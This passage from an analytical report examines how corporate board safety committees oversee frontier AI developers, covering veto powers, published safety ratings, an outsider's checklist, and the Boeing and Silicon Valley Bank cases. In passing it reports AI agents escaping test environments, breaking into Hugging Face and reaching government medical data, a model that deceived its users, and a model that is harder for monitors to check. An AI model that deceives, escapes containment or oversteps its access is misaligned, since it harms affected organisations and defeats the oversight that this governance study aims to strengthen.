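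OpenAI has since built a way to carry out such stops. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), its Control Room system can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and it refuses every request if the system itself fails. Similarly, under the model charter, executives can't proceed without written confirmation, so the committee's silence counts as a refusal.

Automatic pauses will sometimes interrupt harmless work. Suppose that during a quarter-long run, the monitoring raises 20 alerts that staff can't clear in time, and 19 of them are false. If each false alarm pauses the run for three hours, the run loses 57 hours, or less than 3% of the quarter. That seems a reasonable loss for catching the one real escape, but it would be much less reasonable with 200 false alarms. The committee should therefore see the count each quarter and, if it climbs, ask staff to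 improve the monitoring rather than loosen the trigger.

When the committee votes on a restart, it needs evidence that the company has repaired the fault. Under the federal guidance, which is a good starting point, a developer should check that the monitoring, logs, network access limits and shutdown mechanism all work before restarting agents. It should also have preserved the model and its environment for investigators. A committee could ask its own technical staff to confirm each item, then record which members voted to restart and why.

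### Whether an unused veto has any force

As far as the public knows, the SSC has requested delays but never ordered a halt. In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* (2025), the committee's chair described its power as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A sceptic could conclude that the committee has the power to halt only in theory. If directors never use it, executives may stop taking it seriously, and the directors may become afraid to use it. The first veto would then probably come over a very valuable model, when the pressure to give way was greatest.

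One argument for giving the committee a veto is that it mostly works before it is used, because executives who expect a refusal fix the problem before they ask. Suppose adding a safeguard would delay a launch by two weeks and cost the company 20 units of money. If executives skip it and the committee blocks the launch after customers have heard about it, the company loses 100. Executives comparing these costs will add the safeguard whenever they think the chance of a veto is above 20%.

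Suppose three hypothetical committees each review 20 launches. The strict one would block 40% of launches that lacked the safeguard. Executives know this and always add it, so the committee never vetoes a launch. The lenient one would block only 10%, so executives always leave the safeguard out and the committee blocks about two launches. The passive one would block none, and executives never add the safeguard. The strict and passive committees both have zero vetoes, although the strict one made every launch safer and the passive one changed nothing. The lenient committee looks the toughest because it has the most vetoes, even though about 18 of its launches went ahead without the safeguard.

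A committee's influence is better judged by what executives changed or withdrew before it met, and why, than by how many vetoes it issued. Few vetoes don't prove that a committee is influential either. OpenAI's decision to skip GPT-6.1 Astra could be an example of anticipation, since executives may have expected the SSC to reject a model that deceived its users. It could equally have been an ordinary product decision, as Altman suggested. The model's predecessor was less than a month old, so skipping a version mattered less to OpenAI than it might have at another time.

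Anticipation also depends on executives believing that the committee would act, and practice can make that more credible. In 2023 OpenAI planned safety drills and a fast-track process for emergencies, both run by staff. Its Safety and Security Committee could run its own drill each year by ordering a halt, without warning, to a real but unimportant training run, checking how long the run takes to stop, and then voting on whether to restart it. The directors would learn whether their order reaches the engineers, and the executives would see the committee order a halt.

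## Judging a committee from outside

Investors, regulators and journalists almost never see a safety committee at work, so they have to judge it from documents and from what the company does afterwards. Published ratings help them assess the documents. In the most detailed rating, only two of twelve AI developers scored well on oversight by a board committee. But good documents don't prove that a committee is effective. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee would have passed most checks on paper in the week before the bank failed.

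### How SaferAI scored board oversight

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, published that rating in December 2025. Its researchers read the safety frameworks of twelve developers and scored each on 65 criteria. The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Campos and colleagues define oversight as the board's supervision of senior managers' decisions about risk, and treat audit as a separate function, shielded from peer pressure.

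Each criterion has seven possible scores from 0% to 100%. A developer gets 0% if its framework never mentions the subject, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

SaferAI's criterion on board committees is whether a committee of directors oversees all decisions involving risk. SaferAI prefers a dedicated risk committee but accepts an audit committee or another designated one. At a minimum, the framework must describe an active role for the board.

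| Developer | Score | Board's role in its safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | The SSC can review executives' decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions |
| Naver, a South Korean internet company | 90% | The board or its risk management committee makes the final decision |
| Anthropic | 25% | The board approves policy changes and receives reports, with no designated committee |
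| Microsoft and Magic, a start-up | 10% | Minimal |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | 0% | None that SaferAI credited |

SaferAI counted three developers with this kind of oversight, but the third, Anthropic, had no designated committee in its framework. Naver and OpenAI tied for the highest score, although their boards have different roles. Naver's directors make the final decision before a model goes ahead, whereas OpenAI's framework lets executives decide and directors intervene afterwards.

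The overall ranking is a poor guide to board committees because the criterion on them accounts for only 2.5% of a developer's total score. It makes up half of the oversight score, which is a fifth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. Google DeepMind scored 20% overall, and a committee as well described as OpenAI's would have raised that only to about 22%. The other half of the oversight score is for bodies outside the board. Anthropic got 75% on that half for its Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI got nothing, so Anthropic came out ahead on oversight, 50% to 45%.

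### Why a score of zero can be wrong

SaferAI scored only what developers had written in their safety frameworks, which kept the comparison fair between companies that publish a lot and companies that publish little. But boards usually describe their committees in charters and proxy statements. Meta scored zero even though the charter of its Audit & Privacy Committee mentions generative AI, so an outsider would be wrong to conclude from the score that no directors were responsible.

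A score can also be too high if a developer doesn't do what it promised or if the promised process is poor. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a report on the model's tests. A company can earn a high mark for hiring outside auditors even if they lack the expertise to find problems.

Written policies change, too. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Anthropic now has a safety and risk committee with two members. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils that could take part in decisions. A later version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell whom to ask. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so anyone quoting a company's score should check which edition it comes from.

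### The AI Safety Index and other ratings

The best-known rating of 2026 is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six subject areas, using evidence on 37 indicators that they could weight as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' letter grades for each area, then averaged the areas.

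Anthropic received the best grade for governance and accountability, a B. OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai failed.

These grades reveal little about board committees. This area has only four indicators, and three concern whistleblowing. The fourth, on company structure and mandate, covers whether binding legal commitments put safety ahead of profit. A company could create an excellent safety committee with little change to its grade. The index does have an indicator for risk governance under safety frameworks, but for that one the institute used SaferAI's criteria and drew on its evidence. Poor results on both ratings are therefore largely the same finding.

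The experts' comments are more useful than the letters because they address who controls particular decisions. The experts found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of executives. They also recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group.

The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information. It also sent the companies a survey, but only five of the nine completed it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute acknowledges that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were true. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face or the Accord.

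Other assessments include one that the University of California, Berkeley published in April 2026. It covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among others, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Ratings like these are a quick way to find a company that has written nothing down, but to judge a particular committee, an outsider has to look for signs that it has acted.

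### A checklist in two columns

The first column of the checklist can be filled in from documents. The second needs an event with a date.

| Subject | What is written | What has been done |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The company publishes the full text, including powers over training, internal use and release | The committee has used one of those powers |
| Members | Names, jobs and investments in AI | Attendance figures, and cases where a member stepped aside |
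| Meetings | A minimum number a year | The number held last year, and the dates of any urgent ones |
| Dissent | A rule that minutes record disagreement | A vote that was not unanimous, or an auditor's confirmation that the minutes contain objections |
| Decisions | Power to refuse or delay | A named model or plan that changed, and how |
| Audit findings | Auditors report directly to the committee | A serious finding that the auditor, rather than the company, has declared closed |

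The entries in the second column differ in how hard they are to fake. Any committee can hold meetings, but a company has to give something up to change a decision or make a repair that an outside auditor must confirm. Changes that executives made before a meeting because they expected a refusal also count as evidence, though outsiders will rarely hear about them.

An outsider can also grade each entry by who vouches for it, and leave it blank if no one does. A company's own announcement is the weakest evidence. A statement under oath or in a filing with a securities regulator is better, because lying there can bring penalties. Confirmation from someone who saw the records and doesn't depend on the company is best. Adding up a total would be a mistake, because five easy entries would then outweigh one hard one.

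Investors, regulators and journalists can fill in different parts of the table. Investors can ask to meet the committee's chair, and they have some leverage because they can vote against the chair's re-election. Under Delaware law, a shareholder with a proper purpose can also demand a committee's minutes, but a shareholder who suspects wrongdoing has to show credible grounds for the suspicion. A regulator with legal powers can interview members separately and compare the minutes with engineers' records. This can reveal things a charter would not, such as minutes that describe a thorough discussion of a failed test when the engineers who ran it were never asked about it.

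Journalists have no right to documents, but they can ask specific questions that are awkward to refuse, such as when the committee last met and whether it approved the latest release or only heard about it. The answers would not help an attacker, so a refusal is worth reporting. Asking whether the committee is effective will get a prepared statement. Journalists' other main sources are former employees and court records.

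### OpenAI and Silicon Valley Bank on the same checklist

OpenAI is the obvious AI company to judge this way because its committee is the oldest and has left the most evidence. Silicon Valley Bank is a good comparison because its failure led to the release of records that banks normally keep secret. The last column shows what an outsider could have known in the first week of March 2023, before customers rushed to withdraw their money.

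| Subject | OpenAI's SSC, late 2026 | The bank's risk committee, early March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | One sentence of the 2024 resolution is public, along with powers described in other documents | Published |
| Members | Named in announcements | Named in the proxy statement |
| Meetings | No figure | 18 in 2022, up from seven the year before |
| Dissent | Nothing public | Nothing public |
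| Decisions | Two formal requests for delay, on models nobody has named | Nothing public |
| Audit findings | OpenAI reports that it fixed flaws the outside assessors found in its monitoring, without their confirmation | Nothing public |

The bank does better on the first three rows, even though SaferAI gave OpenAI 90%. An AI developer could match an ordinary listed bank on these points in a week by publishing a few pages.

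OpenAI does better on decisions, and the evidence there is reasonably good because Kolter described the two requests under oath. The entry on audit findings is weaker because the only evidence that the company closed them is its own statement.

The rows left blank for the bank turned out to be the important ones. Federal rules barred it from disclosing its supervisors' 31 open findings, so the public learned of them only when the Federal Reserve published its review seven weeks after the failure. The committee had a charter, named members and 18 meetings, so it would have passed every check an outsider could make.

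The bank's long spell without a chief risk officer in 2022 was public and should have caused alarm. The rise in meetings was more ambiguous, but considering the two together would have helped. The equivalent questions for an AI company are whether the head of safety's post is filled, how long the last two people held it and whom they reported to. The changes to OpenAI's safety leadership in July 2026 are worth noting, though they don't prove that oversight suffered.

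Blanks in the second column are more worrying at an AI company than at a bank, because a bank's examiners can read the minutes in private, though in this case they were too slow to act.

### What a first meeting under the Accord would prove

The six companies that signed the Accord aim to hold a first committee meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027. Announcing such a meeting would show that a company has designated a committee and can convene it. That would be new information about Nvidia and xAI, which both scored zero on SaferAI's board criterion. It would show very little about OpenAI, whose SSC has been meeting since 2024.

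The timetable limits what the directors could review. The companies' minimum internal standards are due on the same day as the meeting, and the outside auditor may have started work only a month before. At that point directors could confirm that the standards exist and that the company has hired someone to check them, but not whether the standards work, because nobody would have had time to test them. If a company announced in February that its committee had "found full compliance", that would mostly mean its paperwork was in order.

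An outsider should conclude little from the fact that a committee met on time. Suppose that half of the committees are serious and half exist for show, and that 90% of the serious ones and 80% of the others would meet on time. These figures are invented, but a single meeting is easy enough to hold that the two rates should be close. Learning that a committee met on time should then raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that it is serious from 50% to only 53%. Missing the date would be stronger evidence and would lower the estimate to 33%.

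Suppose half of all committees are serious, and that within a year half of the serious ones, but only one in twenty of the others, could point to a named decision they had changed. A committee that could do so would have about a 91% chance of being serious. The exact percentages don't matter much. Outsiders learn most from things that a committee for show would find hard to do, such as changing a decision, rather than easy things such as holding a meeting.

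An announcement of the first meeting would be worth more if it included a few details:

- which directors attended, and whether any executives stayed throughout
- whether the auditor spoke to the members alone
- what the committee asked the company to change, and by when
- the date of the next meeting

The third detail gives outsiders something to check. If the committee asks in January for monitoring of every internal test by April, a journalist can ask in May whether the auditor has confirmed that the monitoring is in place. If the committee asks for nothing, the company may already have excellent controls, but that would be a surprising result for a first review after a year in which models from several developers broke out of their test environments.

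## Whether part-time directors can oversee frontier AI

Even a well-designed safety committee may consist of five people who have other jobs and can give it only a few days a month. Some scholars doubt that boards can monitor any large, complicated company. Others think directors can do it if they check how the company makes decisions and leave the engineering to engineers. A middle view is that directors can oversee such a company only with the support of full-time staff, outside checks or a public regulator. A rough time budget and the record of Boeing's safety committee support the middle view, although Boeing's regulator also missed the problem.

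### The doubts about boards

*Are Boards Designed to Fail?*, a 2016 review by management researchers Boivie, Bednar and colleagues, argues that directors of large, complex companies face so many obstacles to obtaining, processing and sharing information that effective monitoring is implausible. Even able, diligent directors working with honest executives will miss most of what happens at a company they visit several times a year. In an older McKinsey survey, *Improving board governance*, directors themselves reported that their boards struggled to understand business risks and to make time for them.

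Frontier AI adds to each of the difficulties part-time directors already face. Few directors know how engineers train and test models. Shareholders lose money when a release is delayed, while the people a model might harm have no vote. A committee can also be too slow to respond, since escaped agents can reach another company's systems before the directors can meet.

SaferAI's researchers found signs of the problem in developers' safety policies, concluding in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that chief executives mostly keep substantial discretion over whether a model goes ahead, without enough challenge from the board. But these are the arrangements companies have chosen so far, and a board with more power might do better.

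### The case for checking the process

The American law professor Melvin Eisenberg argued in *The Structure of the Corporation* (1976) that a board can't run a large company but can monitor its executives and replace them if necessary. On this view, a director of an AI company doesn't need to understand a training run, just as an airline director doesn't need to know how to land a plane. The director asks whether staff set limits before they test, whether someone independent checks the results, and what happens to employees who report problems.

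Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware law has required directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them information about the company's central risks, and not to ignore its warnings. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors, largely because the board seemed to have had no such system for airplane safety before two 737 MAX airliners crashed. The case ended in a $237.5 million settlement, which the directors' insurers paid.

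Hospital boards offer a similar model. Most of their members couldn't perform an operation, but they can follow infection rates and decide who may operate. Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care*, surveyed board chairs at American hospitals and found that fewer than half the boards counted quality of care among their top two priorities. Boards of high-performing hospitals were more active on quality than boards of low-performing ones. Good hospitals may attract attentive directors, so the survey can't show that boards improved care.

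In AI governance, Campos and colleagues argue that the board is the only body that oversees senior managers' decisions and is specifically tasked with considering the longer term. They expect that managers without a board would concentrate on short-term performance and ignore risks. This is a good reason to involve a board, but it doesn't show that part-time directors can oversee frontier AI well.

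### The case for giving directors support

In *Board 3.0* (2019), the law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon shared much of the doubters' diagnosis but proposed a remedy. They described directors of listed companies as short of information, resources and motivation. They suggested adding a few directors who, like those at companies owned by private equity firms, would have more time, a larger financial stake and analysts working for them. Their aim was better returns for shareholders, so members of a safety committee should not have the larger stake, but the extra time and the analysts would be just as useful to them.

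Campos and colleagues also think a board needs help. They warn that without regular checks by independent groups, a company's risk processes can become "purely performative". They add that internal auditors may lack technical expertise, so an AI developer would also need outside testers.

No supporter of these three positions expects directors to rerun an engineer's tests. The practical disagreement is about how much directors can learn without doing so, which depends partly on how many hours they spend on the job.

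### A time budget for one committee

Directors of public companies spend an average of 242 hours a year on each board, according to the executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2024). An undated edition of the same survey gives 321 hours, but only 95 directors answered that question. Egon Zehnder's *Time Commitment* puts a directorship at 20 to 40 days a year, or 160 to 320 hours at eight hours a day. McKinsey's older *A time for boards to act* gives 24 days, or 192 hours. Directors reported all these figures themselves and have little reason to understate them.

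Those hours cover all of a director's board work, including committees. In the undated Spencer Stuart survey, 18% of public company directors spent ten or more hours a month on the audit committee, the most demanding of the usual three. If members of a safety committee also spent ten hours a month on it, each would spend 120 hours a year, about half the average director's total. Six four-hour meetings, the minimum under the model charter, would take up 24 of those hours and leave 96 for reading, calls and other work. A committee of five would have 600 hours a year in total.

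The reading for one release can be long. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, runs to 232 pages, according to plzai's *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. The card for Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, was about 150 pages, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Directors may also have outside reports to read, such as the 61-page report that METR and Redwood wrote on OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026. A 232-page card and one outside report of that length would total 293 pages.

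Directors can read up to 30 pages of board papers an hour, according to Board Intelligence's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* (2025). The firm sells help with board papers, so it has an interest in showing that they are too long. Thirty pages an hour is optimistic for technical writing, so the table includes a slower speed of ten pages an hour.

| Frontier releases a year | Reading per member at 30 pages an hour | Reading per member at 10 pages an hour |
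|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 hours | 59 hours |
| 4 | 39 hours | 117 hours |
| 6 | 59 hours | 176 hours |

With 96 hours available, a member could read everything about two releases a year at either speed, but everything about four only at the faster speed. Four releases a year is realistic because Anthropic released at least three Opus models between November 2025 and July 2026, as well as models in other families. The table also leaves out the papers on training runs, internal use and incidents.

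A larger committee doesn't solve this, because each member still has to read every page unless they divide up the reading. They might not read it all anyway. Board Intelligence found that directors spend three to four hours on each set of board papers, enough to read 90 to 120 of the 293 pages. In 2024, 57% of directors told the firm that finding the key messages in their papers was like looking for a needle in a haystack.

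A good summary would shorten a director's reading, but checking the results takes far longer. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. A director can read that result in a minute. Going through all 54,000 tasks at five minutes each would take 4,500 hours, more than seven times the committee's yearly total. A 1% sample would take 45 hours, roughly a week's work for one engineer but nearly half a director's free hours. The sample should include tasks that raised no flag, since the flagging system might have missed some misbehaviour.

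One engineer working 1,800 hours a year would therefore give the committee three times as many hours as its five members combined. This is the strongest argument for giving the committee its own staff, and it holds even if the assumptions are well off.

Directors without technical training can still ask useful questions. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reported that the model's "monitorability", roughly how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour, was lower than its predecessor's. OpenAI also described monitoring as an extra layer of protection for the released model. A director who read both points could ask why the company was relying on monitoring for a model that was harder to monitor, but would need an expert to judge the answer.

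### Boeing's safety committee and the door plug

Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing (2019) named as chair a career nuclear submarine officer who had become vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, alongside the chief executive of Duke Energy, a large electricity company, and a former chief executive of Continental Airlines. A retired head of the US Navy joined in October. An AI company would struggle to find directors with more experience of severe technical hazards.

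On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 to repair some rivets and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had filled in the required record of the removal, so no inspector checked the closure.

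No director could have seen the single factory-floor mistake that left the bolts missing, but Boeing's procedure for removing parts had caused compliance problems for at least ten years. Senior leaders knew about problems with the procedure and with training, but the company's safety reviews of both were unfinished when the plane left the factory. The NTSB called Boeing's safety management system, which began operating in 2021, "an immature program". None of the factory workers it interviewed could describe what the system was.

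Before the accident, an expert panel ordered by Congress had also begun examining safety management at Boeing. Boeing's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published the findings in February 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel observed a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture, and a lack of awareness of safety measures at all levels. The FAA later accepted all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

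The panel also looked at executives' pay, on which the safety committee advised. Product safety made up about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022, or about $43,000 of a $1 million bonus.

People who doubt boards can point out that Boeing's committee had qualified members and more than four years to work, yet the company still had a dangerous, well-known production fault. Defenders of process oversight can reply that a committee should look for this kind of fault. Directors can ask which safety problems have come back after managers reported fixing them, or when an overdue review will finish, without knowing how aircraft are built. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA" (NTSB, *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025).

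The committee's limited powers may have been part of the problem. Under Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2024), which the board affirmed ten months after the accident, members can hear from eight senior officials in private and hire their own experts. They must receive updates on significant safety events at every meeting. But their main duty is to "review and, where appropriate, make recommendations", and the charter doesn't let them stop production or hold back a plane. The board can remove them at any time. The 2023 wording may have been different.

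The evidence best fits the case for support, because the people who uncovered the problems did far more work than directors can. The expert panel read more than 4,000 pages and held over 250 interviews. At an hour each, the interviews alone would have taken more time than an average director gives a board in a year.

However, the FAA's record suggests that a public body might not have solved the problem either. Since 2018, FAA inspectors and Boeing had worked through 16 compliance actions involving the removal procedure. Yet in the 12 months to September 2023, inspectors recorded 68 suspected breaches at the factory and didn't cite the procedure in any of them. The NTSB listed the agency's ineffective surveillance as a contributing cause. The FAA also relies on more than 1,000 Boeing employees to carry out tasks on its behalf, such as approving designs, and the panel found that managers could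 still retaliate against them through pay and furlough rankings.

The Boeing accident alone can't settle whether part-time directors can oversee frontier AI. The NTSB's statement of probable cause covers factory training, guidance and oversight but doesn't assess the board committee. The public doesn't know what the directors had heard about the removal procedure, or how many other faults they caught. The accident still shows that a committee needs more than experienced members and private access to safety officers. An AI company's committee could start each quarter with a list of problems that staff have seen more than once. Such a list might have connected the early sightings of OpenAI's escaping agents.

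### Christiano's test of results

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's SSC despite doubting that the AI industry is on track to keep control of its models. He wrote that he joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He wants the rest of the world to judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which would presumably include his own committee's work.

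Christiano's main worry is speed. He expects that once AI systems can do all of AI research, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the industry has made since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He thinks full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years. If he is right about the pace, a committee that met every two months would face about three years' worth of progress between meetings, and limits it approved in March could be useless by May. He calls the evidence for such rapid acceleration very uncertain, but a board could prepare by deciding now which signs of faster progress would trigger weekly meetings or a pause.

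Judging oversight by its results is hard because the worst outcomes are rare. Christiano estimates a 4% risk of losing control of AI in the next year, which leaves the industry a 96% chance of avoiding that even if its oversight is poor. Outsiders therefore need to look at more frequent events, such as models leaving their test environments, and at whether the company found them before the victim did. They can verify, for example, that Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

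Christiano also believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require domestic and international coordination, though he thinks developers can do a lot on their own by improving safeguards, slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence. His views on the risk aren't unusual among people who know the industry. Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned the same week. Coxon said that companies were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control".

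### Whether a company should decide at all

Some critics object to leaving release decisions to AI companies at all. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but called it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one making the decision. He thinks governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

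Jackson's main reason is competition. Users responded to OpenAI's delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and he expects companies that are behind to go ahead despite safety concerns. A board committee can't solve this, because it can delay only its own company's models. A public rule would bind every developer, while a strict committee at one company might just move that company's customers to a developer with a lax committee.

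He also distrusts OpenAI in particular. He writes that the company seemingly didn't tell officials for weeks after its agents gained access to Australian government medical data. Outside testing has limits too, because a public body that can only publish its findings may do so too late to affect a release. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra had made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI had begun releasing Astra 25 days earlier.

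A reader replied to Jackson that since OpenAI created the model, only OpenAI can decide not to release it. The reader is right that OpenAI can withhold its own models, and a government licence wouldn't change that. Jackson wants governments to also be able to refuse a release that the company wants.

The Boeing case suggests a better objection to relying on a regulator. The FAA has had the power to approve or refuse aircraft for decades, yet it still depends on the manufacturer's employees and missed a fault that had recurred for years. An AI regulator would start with fewer experts and a technology that changes faster. It might also give companies an excuse to do less checking themselves. But the public learned why the door plug failed because a government agency could investigate and publish its findings, and no AI company's committee has to give the public that kind of explanation.

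Companies would still need a board committee if the government made the decision, just as banks have both supervisors and risk committees. A regulator would probably see a model only at fixed points, such as before release, so somebody inside the company would have to oversee earlier training and internal use. In the United States the choice is hypothetical for now, because the Accord relies on companies to police themselves.

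### Where the sides differ and what would settle it

| Question | What doubters expect | What supporters expect | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can directors find a technical failure by asking about process? | They'll accept a confident wrong answer | A weak process shows before the failure does | Committees review old cases with known faults |
| Will they block a profitable model? | They'll give way when the cost is high | They will if executives accepted the limit beforehand | Orders that cost a company a launch date, confirmed by an outsider |
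| Do they need their own staff? | Staff will come to depend on executives too | Staff supply the hours that directors lack | The same cases, reviewed with and without staff |
| Can they keep up if AI research speeds up? | Approved limits will be out of date within weeks | Staff can stop work at once, and directors control the restart | How often models pass a limit between meetings |

A company could test its committee on old cases with little effort. It could give members the papers from 12 past reviews, with the outcomes removed, and ask which models they would have held back and why. In six of the cases, staff would have discovered a problem after the review. False alarms matter as much as catches, because a committee that objected to all 12 models would catch every fault. The committee could then repeat the test with new cases and the help of two engineers. If it did no better, the argument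 for giving it staff would be weaker than the time budget suggests. An outside assessor should choose the cases, since executives might pick easy ones.

Directors' incentives are harder to test, because nobody can simulate the pressure of a launch worth billions of dollars. The only real evidence would be cases where directors refused to approve a launch, and companies rarely publish those.

Evidence can settle only part of the question of who should decide whether a model is released. Government testers and the company's committee could each record a verdict on the same models before release, then compare the verdicts with what happened over the following year. If the testers kept finding dangers the committee had missed, the case for giving the testers a veto would be much stronger. But someone who believes no private company should make such decisions for everyone else would still object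 even if the committee had been right every time.
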